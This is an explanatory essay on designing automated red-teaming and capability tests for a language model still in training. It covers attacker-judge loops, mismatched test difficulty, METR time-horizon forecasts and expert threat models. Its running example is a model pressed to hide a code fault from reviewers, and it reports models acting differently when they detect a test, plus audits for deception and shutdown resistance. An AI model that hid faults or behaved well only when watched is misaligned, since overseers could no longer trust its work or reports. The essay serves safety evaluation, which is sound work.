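# Building automated red-teaming tests before a model's capabilities are known

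## Automated red teaming and the problem of a target of unknown capability

Red teaming is adversarial testing in which a group acts as an opponent and looks for weaknesses in a system before a real opponent finds them. It began in military exercises and spread to computer security. AI developers adopted it to find harmful behaviour in language models, and at first people wrote the attacks by hand. In automated red teaming, software, usually another AI model, does this work. The model under test is called the target. The attacker writes adversarial inputs or holds a probing conversation with the target, and the judge, which may be a model or an ordinary program, decides whether the target failed.

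Developers use red-teaming results to decide whether and how to release a new model, so much of the testing has to be ready before anyone has measured what the model can do. This is awkward because the right task difficulty, the right attacker strength and the judge's reliability all depend on the model's capability.

### How the loop works

The basic design dates from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), by Perez, Huang and colleagues. They argued that hand-written test cases were expensive, which limited the number and variety of failures a developer could find. In their design, an attacker model generates many test questions, the target answers them, and a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) picks out the harmful answers. The attacker then learns from the questions that drew harmful answers and writes new ones.

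Perez and colleagues' main target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, under different instructions, and the judge was a much smaller version of Gopher that they had trained to recognise offensive replies. The attacker wrote half a million questions without seeing any examples, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies. Perez and colleagues then improved the attacker by showing it successful questions as examples, training it further on such questions, and using reinforcement learning, which gave it a higher reward the more offensive the judge rated the reply. The most aggressive version drew offensive replies to over 40% of its questions, but 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had settled on one pattern that worked. It succeeded more often but its questions were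 less varied, and a test without variety will miss the failures that nobody thought of.

The loop can also run inside a single conversation. When Perez and colleagues let the attacker read the target's last reply before writing its next message, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, so a test that stopped after one question would have missed some of them. Later tools give the attacker more options. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source program in which the attacker, which Anthropic calls the "auditor", starts from a seed, a short human-written description of a scenario. According to Anthropic, the attacker can then send messages, invent tools for the target and simulate their output, or roll the conversation back and try another route. The first release covered 14 frontier models and 111 seeds.

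The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds within the allowed number of attempts. Its accuracy depends on the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. For many behaviours, as *When Scanners Lie* (2026) points out, there is no agreed ground truth, so the judge's verdicts are used in its place. Perez and colleagues had already noted that missed failures do more damage than false alarms. People can review the flagged cases and discard the false alarms, but failures that the judge misses are left out of the count.

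### Three uses of the same loop

The term "red teaming" covers work with different aims. A developer may want to test how well a target's safeguards resist attacks, in which case an attacker tries to get past them and a judge decides whether the attacker succeeded.

In tests for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, the target is by contrast supposed to do its best. The attacker acts more like an examiner who sets problems, and the testers focus on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, training and computing power to bring out what a model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation in practical terms as one that produces an upper limit on the model's score on some measure of risk in a given deployment.

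Auditing examines what a model tends to do when nobody has set it a problem or tried to break its safeguards. The attacker builds a situation in which deception, for example, would be possible, and the judge reads the transcript for signs of it. Anthropic says its researchers think up scenarios in which an agent's failure would do harm, write them as simulated deployments, run them with Petri and then read the transcripts themselves. It also says Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists adversarial auditing, alongside fixed tests and monitoring during training and deployment.

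In practice people mix these aims up. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds the line between red teaming and capability elicitation particularly unclear and notes that many use the terms interchangeably. Automation has made this worse, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), because a red-teaming exercise that runs thousands of scored attacks begins to look like an ordinary safety benchmark. The confusion matters most when there are no failures, because the safeguard may have held or the target may have been unable to solve the problem, and these are very different findings.

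### A circle between test and target

Whichever of these aims a builder has, they need to know roughly how capable the target is to choose a suitable test, but they need a suitable test to find that out. We can call this the bootstrapping problem, though that is not an established technical term.

Perez and colleagues hardly faced the problem of unknown capability, because their target already existed and their attacker was the same underlying model, which made the two evenly matched. They considered this an advantage and expected a large overlap between the target's problems and those the attacker could find. A builder preparing tests for a model still in training cannot count on an even match or a large overlap.

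Automating the writing of the tests does not help much either. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) uses a language model to design the tasks and instructs it to produce ones that "can distinguish between models with varying levels of expertise". This is the right instruction, but whether a task separates two models depends on how capable each one is, and the designing model has no measurements of an untested target.

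A rough guess at the model's capability is enough to pick a first test, and testers can use the first results to correct the guess. But a badly matched test often returns a plausible number, so nobody notices that the guess needs correcting.

### Four ways a test can be wrong for its target

In a hypothetical example, a developer has one model, M, on the market and a successor, N, in training. The developer wants to know whether N could, and would, hide a fault in software it was supposed to repair, so it collects 100 broken programs. In each test, the target repairs one program while the attacker, playing a dishonest manager, presses it over several messages to leave a fault behind. The judge then reads the conversation and the finished program, and records a failure if the program contains a fault that would get past a code review.

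The tasks may be too easy. Suppose the only review is an automatic check of whether the program runs. Almost any fault gets past it, both models go along with the manager, and the team records 97 failures for M and 98 for N. N may be far better than M at deceiving a careful reviewer, but these tasks cannot show it. This is a ceiling effect, in which nearly all models score at the top and the test no longer separates them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how this happens to fixed tests. As models improve, the easy items are the first to stop distinguishing between them, and a high score means less even if it is computed correctly. Easy items are also simpler to replace, because many more people can write and check them. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported in July that frontier models were becoming too capable for hacking benchmarks in this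 way.

The tasks may instead be too hard. If each program runs to a hundred thousand lines and specialists inspect it painstakingly, M and N both score 0, whether N is close to succeeding or nowhere near it. This is a floor effect. Nearly all the models score zero, and the test cannot show progress until some model suddenly starts to pass. The floor also makes it hard to tell how difficult the test is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, but it has few good scores for the newest benchmarks and concludes that it probably overestimates their difficulty.

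*ACEA* (2026) pits an attacking system against a defensive one over a chatbot that holds invented secrets. When the chatbot was itself fully hardened against attack, the attacker's score stuck at the bottom of its scale and the defender's at the top. The defender's score then mostly reflected the chatbot's own refusals, and the curve that should have shown improvement was flat. The trials were small, with four defences, four targets and thirty rounds each, but the conclusion that results depend on the choice of target seems sound.

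A third possibility is that the tasks suit N well but the attacker is too weak. The manager's requests are crude, N refuses them all, and the team records no failures. A more skilful attacker might have persuaded N in 30 of the 100 cases. An attacker that was good enough for the last model may not be good enough for N. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had people attack models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to red team as they grew, while the other types tested showed no trend with size. So the effort needed to red team a target depends on its training as well as its size. When the target is more capable than the attacker, red teaming becomes what *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) calls a weak-to-strong problem.

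Finally, the target may be too capable for the judge or the test environment. Suppose N gives in to the manager and hides its faults so well that the judge misses them. The team records 3 failures where a human expert would have found 40. In practice, older judges do grade newer targets. When Anthropic released Bloom, a tool that generates tests for a chosen behaviour, it used Claude Opus 4.1 as the evaluator at every stage, and the tested models included the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The scores are not necessarily wrong, but someone has to check whether the judge can still recognise the target's failures.

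The environment can fail even if the judge does not. N may notice that the company has no past correspondence and that the manager writes like a test script, and change its behaviour as a result. For this reason, Anthropic added measures to make scenarios more realistic in *Petri 2.0* (2026). The evidence is mixed on whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. An artificial environment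 can therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is.

### What a score of 0% can mean

Suppose that N has finished training and the team records 0 failures in 100 tests. Any of three explanations could produce this score. N may be safe, meaning that it could have hidden a fault and a capable attacker pressed it to, but it refused. N may be incapable, meaning that it went along with the manager every time but hid the faults so badly that any reviewer would catch them. Or the test may be weak, because the attacker was clumsy, the judge missed the faults, or N recognized that it was being tested.

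The developer should respond differently to each explanation. If N declined under real pressure, the result gives some reason for confidence. If N was willing to cheat but lacked the skill, that willingness is a warning, and the protection will last only until better tools or further training supply that skill. If the test was weak, the developer learns almost nothing about N from it. Reading the transcripts helps to distinguish a refusal from a failed attempt, but it helps less in judging whether N would also have refused a better attacker, since the transcripts don't include one.

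Perez and colleagues wrote that if no test case draws out harmful behaviour, this is evidence of low risk on the kind of cases tested. Arguments for releasing a model often need more than that. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they often rest on the premise that a model which does not show a capability in evaluations probably cannot cause harm with it. The premise holds only if the evaluation would have brought out the capability if the model had it, and we can't be confident of that without already knowing something about the model.

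### Why the tests cannot wait for the model

Waiting to build tests until a model is finished and measured would avoid the problem of unknown capability, but it would delay release. Building a behavioural test by hand involves constructing environments, running models, reading transcripts and combining the results, and a developer with a finished model wants to release it soon. Many developers no longer wait until then to start testing, so their tests have to be ready while the model is still changing. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that companies are investing in tests they can use throughout development, partly so that they can correct weaknesses during training.

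The frontier, meaning the hardest tasks that the most capable model can do at a given time, also moves while the builders work. Anthropic writes in its post on Bloom that evaluations generally take a long time to develop and then risk becoming obsolete, either because their contents end up in the training data of new models or because capabilities improve until the evaluation "no longer really tests what we're interested in". Bloom shortens the delay a great deal, with four sets of tests taking only a few days to devise, refine and generate. But the builders still don't know what the target can do, so a set of tests made in days can be as badly matched to it as one made in months.

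Late testing creates a further problem when the capability is dangerous. A common plan is to look for precursors, lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous one, and to halt development or deployment when a model shows them. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that this plan assumes a gap between the two, in time and computing effort, large enough for evaluators to detect the precursor before the full capability appears. Each month spent building a test after the model is finished leaves evaluators less time to do this.

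Waiting for the model to be finished would not remove the circularity. Evaluators could then test it directly, but their first tests would still have been designed with earlier models in mind. Until it is finished, they can only infer its capabilities from existing models.

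## Estimating a new model's capabilities from earlier and weaker models

A team building tests for an unfinished model needs a first estimate of how capable the model will be. The estimate should be a range, because the team has to decide how easy the easiest tests should be and how hard the hardest, and a single figure would only show where to centre them. The team can compare the new model with older ones, extend the trend of past scores, measure smaller models of the same family, or test unfinished versions during training. Only the trend is available before training starts, because the other methods require running the new model or a close relative.

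### Comparison with models already tested

The simplest method is to run the new model and an older, previously evaluated one on the same benchmarks. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, calls this a relative capability assessment and discusses it mainly as a way to assess risk. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than a model the developer has already judged safe to release, it probably adds no biological risk. A test builder can use the same scores to set the difficulty of new tests. In the earlier example of a released model M and its successor N, tasks that M usually completes would form the easy end of N's tests, and tasks that M only just fails would come near the middle.

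The Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate with broader abilities and still separate strong models. Developers also have to prompt both models identically, keep test questions out of the training data and compare the models at similar stages of development. They need to find out whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance. To reduce the problem of ceiling effects on single benchmarks, Epoch AI, a research institute, combines at least four scores per model into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks, and Epoch AI reports in its *Epoch impact report 2025* that it predicts benchmark performance well.

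The method works best on models weaker than the reference. A new frontier model has no stronger model to compare it with, and comparing it with weaker models gives only a minimum difficulty for its tests. The method can also miss a new kind of ability. The Forum notes that a model that has learned to operate a computer may need separate assessment, even if it scores lower than its predecessors on ordinary benchmarks. A small gain in score can mean real progress towards a dangerous ability when the model is already close to the danger threshold.

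### Extending the trend of benchmark scores

To find a maximum, builders have to look at how fast models improve. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of forecasting this. Two predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. The other four first estimate the model's general ability, then predict the score from that estimate. The measure of general ability may be a single number that summarises a table of benchmark results, or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers and pick the better one.

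For their main forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used a straight line to predict the best Elo rating at a given date, and then an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from the rating:

Elo = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e × Elo + f)))

The constants c, d, e and f were estimated from existing models. The curve is S-shaped because scores cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. A steady rise in general ability therefore raises the score slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few hard questions are left.

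Each of the six methods was fitted to older models and used to predict the scores of newer ones, in a test covering 38 models and six benchmarks. Predicting a model's Elo rating from its release date, and then its score from that rating, had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the date. Using the summary of benchmark results gave a slightly smaller error of 8.2 points, but some public frontier models lack the benchmark scores it requires, while nearly all have an Elo rating. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the results give little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

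In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for January 2026 on three benchmarks for agents. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, Cybench of tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench of seven machine-learning research problems, scored so that 1 is the level of human experts. They distinguished low elicitation, which used their own simple harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act), from high elicitation, which used the best agents on public leaderboards. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the best results at the end of 2025.

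| Benchmark | Forecast, low elicitation | Forecast, high elicitation | Best result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.13 (five of the seven problems) |

The best agents fell about six points short of the forecast on SWE-bench Verified. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that a prediction of 85% by mid-2025 was also too high, and calls progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow. Faults in SWE-bench also make scores near the top hard to interpret. On Cybench, however, the best agents beat the 66% forecast by 16 points, so a builder who relied on it would have made the hacking tests too easy. On RE-Bench they passed the expert level about a year before the central estimate of December 2026, though still within the very wide interval of August 2025 to May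 2033. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because most of their data came from models that did not yet reason at length before answering.

The 54% forecast is harder to check because it applies to a simple harness. *AI in 2025* reports 74% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, which suggests that 54% was too low, but only runs with the same harness could confirm that. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench Verified problems in Pimpale and colleagues' harness and 62.2% in the best public one. They forecast a score of 90% in March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028 with low elicitation. An estimate of N's capabilities therefore needs to specify a level of elicitation, and for dangerous capabilities it is safer to assume the higher level.

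### METR's time horizon

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast scores on benchmarks hard enough for future models, because nobody has built them yet. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, avoids this problem by measuring all tasks in the same unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

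To obtain the human times, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which we can write as:

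P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, since the formula gives one half when t equals h.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates, which can differ widely. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's original estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The right figure for a builder to use depends on the harm. An attacker who can try many times needs only an occasional success, so even the 50% horizon may be too short. For sabotage that has to work the first time, the builder should use the shorter horizon at a higher success rate.

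The human times are probably the weakest part of the method. METR thinks they are too long, because its contractors know less about the task than someone who does similar work every day. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to see how much such errors matter. METR leaves out failed human attempts, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could be wrong as well, but this possible bias remains untested.

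When test builders time their own tasks with similar people under similar conditions, an error that affects all the human times equally matters less, because it changes the task times and the horizon by the same proportion. It matters more if they take a published horizon and guess how long their own tasks would take.

### From a doubling time to a range of tests

METR's original paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible acceleration to every four months in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, estimates a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The estimates differ mostly because they start in different years, since the revised data still give a doubling time of about 196 days, or six and a half months, when measured from 2019.

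Suppose that M has a horizon of 4 hours and that N will be ready in six months. If the trend continues, N's horizon in hours will be:

4 × 2^(time until release / doubling time)

| Doubling time | N's horizon after six months | If release slips to nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 7 hours | about 10 hours |
| 4 months | about 11 hours | about 19 hours |
| 89 days | about 17 hours | about 34 hours |

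N's tests have to cover tasks from 7 to 17 hours, with some beyond each end. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it cannot to bracket the model's ability. Tests clustered around 7 hours would risk a ceiling effect, and tests clustered around 17 hours would risk a floor effect. A three-month delay doubles the top of the range, so the builders should redo the calculation whenever the release date moves.

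The starting figure is uncertain too. Lee reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The choice of statistical method also affects estimates more as models approach the limit of what the suite can measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

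There are reasons to doubt any constant doubling time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimated GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes in 2023 and o1's at about 40 at the end of 2024, so models covered most of this easier range in that period. Growth in those years may overstate how fast horizons would grow today at the same pace of improvement. *METR Time Horizons* also expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because it attributes the recent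 speed to rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning, which cannot continue at that rate once it makes up a sizable share of all computing costs.

The most recent evidence instead suggests that progress has sped up. METR spent almost three months examining internal data at Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own benchmark index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models. Outside testers who work from public models may therefore underestimate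 a new model's capabilities. The index does not convert directly into hours, but it gives test builders more reason to add hard tasks than to remove them.

A forecast can also fail within months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* studies tasks that a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its authors had predicted that time horizons on such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The paper puts the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because the model comes close to the top of the paper's tests.

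### Narrowing the range during training

Once training is under way, a developer that has trained smaller models in the same way as the planned large one can also plot their scores against training compute and extend the curve. Pimpale and colleagues note that earlier methods for predicting a new family's larger models from its existing scores need results on several benchmarks first. The small models must also resemble the large one in everything but size. A curve fitted to last year's family doesn't account for this year's better training methods, so it tends to underestimate the new model. The same problem arises if the large model gets extra training after the main run or more computing power when it answers.

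Abilities that appear abruptly are the hardest to predict from small models. On some tasks, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then jumped. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose 2023 work Pimpale and colleagues summarise, showed that such jumps depend heavily on the scoring, so progress can look sudden on one measure and smooth on another. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get every one right. If its success rate on each step rises from 60% to 80% and then to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.6% to 11% and then to 60%. A builder who had measured single steps in the smaller models could have anticipated the jump. The jump still matters for safety, because an attack that needs all ten steps does no harm until the model can complete them together.

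The other source of early evidence is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. Testing a checkpoint does not require assuming that the new model resembles earlier ones, but the checkpoint may be a poor guide to the finished version. The Frontier Model Forum warns that benchmark scores may be uninformative before fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, among other things. Some developers test a checkpoint close to release and then use automatic measurements to confirm that later changes stay within set limits. The Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable and that developers make cautious assumptions about how much the model may still change.

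Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Developers can track perplexity on scientific or technical texts throughout training, before the model can take an ordinary test. A fall in perplexity on texts about computer security suggests that the model knows more about the subject, but gives little information about whether the finished model, with tools and a good harness, could break into a computer.

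### What a general estimate leaves out

Red-teaming tests usually measure a narrower skill than general capability estimates do. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work by Owen, who could use training compute to predict average performance across a large set of tasks, but not performance on individual tasks. METR's results also show that a model's success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but the horizons themselves were very different, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

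The gap is large even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents, working on their own, succeed in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% that involve launching them and 25% that involve writing code to run finished models. In October 2026 the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, although in February METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours on METR's own tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from OpenAI's figures that horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's and, at 80% success, are growing much more slowly. The claim that they are shorter seems sound, since METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. The claim about slower growth depends on the success rate used. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour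 tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so at these lower success rates the horizon more than doubled in seven months.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This suggests that it is risky to leave the design of red-teaming tests entirely to a model.

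In the example of M and N, the builders can get a fair idea of which programs N could repair from a horizon for software tasks. They can infer much less from it about whether N could hide a fault from a careful reviewer, because that requires both programming skill and a good sense of what reviewers look for, and no published trend measures the combination.

The estimate also does not cover whether N would agree to leave a fault in the program. Some developers run capability tests on versions with weaker safety training so that refusals do not hide ability. The released version's response depends largely on its later training, which the developer may change a few weeks before release, so two versions of N with the same horizon could respond to the dishonest manager in opposite ways. The builders can use the range to choose programs of suitable difficulty, but they will have to test N to learn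 how often it gives in.

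## Using expert judgement to write the first tests and rate their difficulty

General capability trends don't show how well a new model would hide a fault from a careful code reviewer, so test builders have to ask people who know the work. Before the model has produced any results, experts can describe how harm would come about, pick the point where a model would make the most difference, write example scenarios, define a harmful answer and estimate how hard each test will be. Most of the published evidence on how well experts do these tasks concerns their estimates of difficulty and timing, and it is not encouraging.

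### From a route to harm to a rated test

Experts usually begin with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm with the AI model and how. The most useful threat models describe a chain of steps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, calls for a "step by step causal pathway" from the model's help to the harm. One developer scores 11% for risk modelling. Its policy sets a threshold for "material uplift" towards weapons but does not explain how the uplift would lead to an attack. A test builder can't do much with such a threshold, because "material uplift" is not a task that anyone can give a model.

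In the example of M and N, the steps might be that the manager asks for a fault, N finds a place in the program where one would do damage, N disguises it, a reviewer passes the program, and the company ships it. To find the step where a model would help most, experts can estimate the chance of success at each step, given success at the steps before it, and multiply the estimates. Suppose a dishonest manager without AI has a 90% chance of finding a willing programmer, an 80% chance that the programmer can write a damaging fault, a 5% chance that it gets past a specialist reviewer, and a 90% chance that the program then ships. The whole plan has about a 3% chance of working. Using N to raise the chance of writing a damaging fault to 100% would increase the total only to 4%, while using it to raise the chance of getting past the reviewer to 50% would increase the total to 32%. The tests should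 therefore concentrate on disguise, even though writing the fault is easier to test.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how that risk would change if AI reached particular capabilities. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Nobody can check such small probabilities against events, but comparing them across capabilities helps a builder decide which capabilities to test first.

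Experts should also write down the assumptions in a chain of steps. *Declare and Justify* lists several, including that the threat model is comprehensive, that the test task is a valid stand-in for the real one, and that any precursor ability is necessary for the dangerous one. If attackers can skip a step, a model that fails a test of that step may still be dangerous. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* adds that a precursor and the dangerous ability could appear together because a third factor produces both. In that case, even a correct chain gives no early warning.

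The experts then have to define a harmful answer, which is difficult. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. One pointed out that a model may answer a request for bomb-making instructions with inaccurate or fictional ones. A judge that only looks for refusals would record a failure where a chemist might see no danger. Another thought that only professionals could assess the accuracy of answers about poison gas. Two found it hard to decide whether giving a user a singer's lyrics violated copyright, and one was unsure about prompts on cannabis because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked. The experts should therefore write a standard that specifies whether an answer has to be accurate to count as harmful, and which country's law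 applies. For N, they also have to specify the reviewer, since a colleague with ten minutes and a security specialist with a week would catch very different numbers of faults.

Experts can rate a task's difficulty by estimating how long a skilled person would need, the unit METR uses for its time horizons, or what share of people in a given profession would succeed. Words such as "hard" and "moderate" are of little use because nobody can compare them across experts or check them against results. Experts should estimate N's chance of success separately. A security specialist knows from experience how long it takes to disguise a fault but has no experience of N, and tasks that take people much longer are not always much harder for a model.

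### From open-ended probing to automated tests

Developers brought in outside experts even when red teaming was still mostly manual. For example, external experts tested OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022, according to the company's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists creating new safety measurements among the benefits of such exercises.

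Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes how to turn exploratory testing into measurement. Subject experts first write a threat model and probe an AI model ad hoc. As they learn more, they standardise their methods and refine the inputs that draw out harmful behaviour. A language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations on those inputs. Anthropic reported using this procedure for national security risks and election integrity, and also worked with specialist organisations on child safety and extremism.

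The expert stage takes a lot of time. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* describes an exercise in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months red-teaming one model, using a version without the public version's monitoring and enforcement tools. An important aim was to turn their knowledge into automated tests that Anthropic could repeat. Anthropic says the work requires trusted partners and strong security because the information is likely to be sensitive. This secrecy also makes it difficult for outsiders to check how hard the tests are.

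Experts writing tests for an unfinished model, N, can't probe it yet, so they have to use M. They will naturally keep the inputs that worked on M and drop the ones it refused or lacked the skill to carry out. But N may be able to carry out some of the dropped inputs, and its training may have removed the weaknesses that the kept inputs relied on. It makes sense to save the failed attempts too, with a note on whether M refused or lacked the skill. Those that failed because M lacked the skill are good candidates for the harder end of N's tests.

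Outside the large developers, subject experts seem to play a much smaller part. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, all with a background in computer science, and none reported working with experts from other fields on red teaming. Twenty of them treated red teaming as a search through the space of possible prompts, and they judged their work by success rate, coverage and diversity. Such a search needs a model to test, so it can't show how difficult the prompts will be for a model that does not exist yet. Nineteen worked only with single-turn prompts, which would rule out the dishonest manager, who presses N over several messages.

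Fifteen of the interview participants were PhD students and only three worked in industry, and the selection criteria excluded work on security exploits and code generation. The interviews are therefore weak evidence about a developer's private tests, but they are more useful for understanding public datasets, which many testers rely on because they have nothing else.

Some tools try to combine the two stages. Faculty's *Beyond manual red teaming* describes a program in which a human expert can take over an automatically generated conversation at any point and continue it by hand. Faculty tried it with seven biologists on two models and advises caution about the numbers. Letting experts take over seems sensible for an unfamiliar model, since they can spend their time on the conversations where the automated attacker got stuck.

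### How Petri turns a seed into a test

With Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, the expert only has to write a seed in plain language. For N, a seed might read: "The target repairs software for a small company. Its manager wants a fault left in the program and becomes more insistent. Find out whether the target agrees and whether it hides what it did." The attacker model plans from the seed, invents the company and the manager, gives the target simulated tools for reading and editing files, and adapts its messages to the target's replies. A judge then scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on several scales, such as deception and general concern, so that researchers can find the worst conversations quickly. Anthropic says testing one idea about a model's behaviour this way takes only minutes of hands-on work.

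The 111 seeds in the pilot covered behaviours such as deception, excessive agreement with users, encouragement of delusions, resistance to shutdown, power-seeking and cooperation with harmful requests. Average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 across the models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring slightly lower than GPT-5 at the low-risk end. Anthropic warned that Claude's tendency to speculate about being in a test complicated the comparison. It also considered 111 scenarios too few to explore many unusual cases, and wrote that using current AI systems as auditors "imposes some fundamental limits on the effectiveness of our tests". A current auditor may therefore fail to carry out a good seed that an expert has written for a future model.

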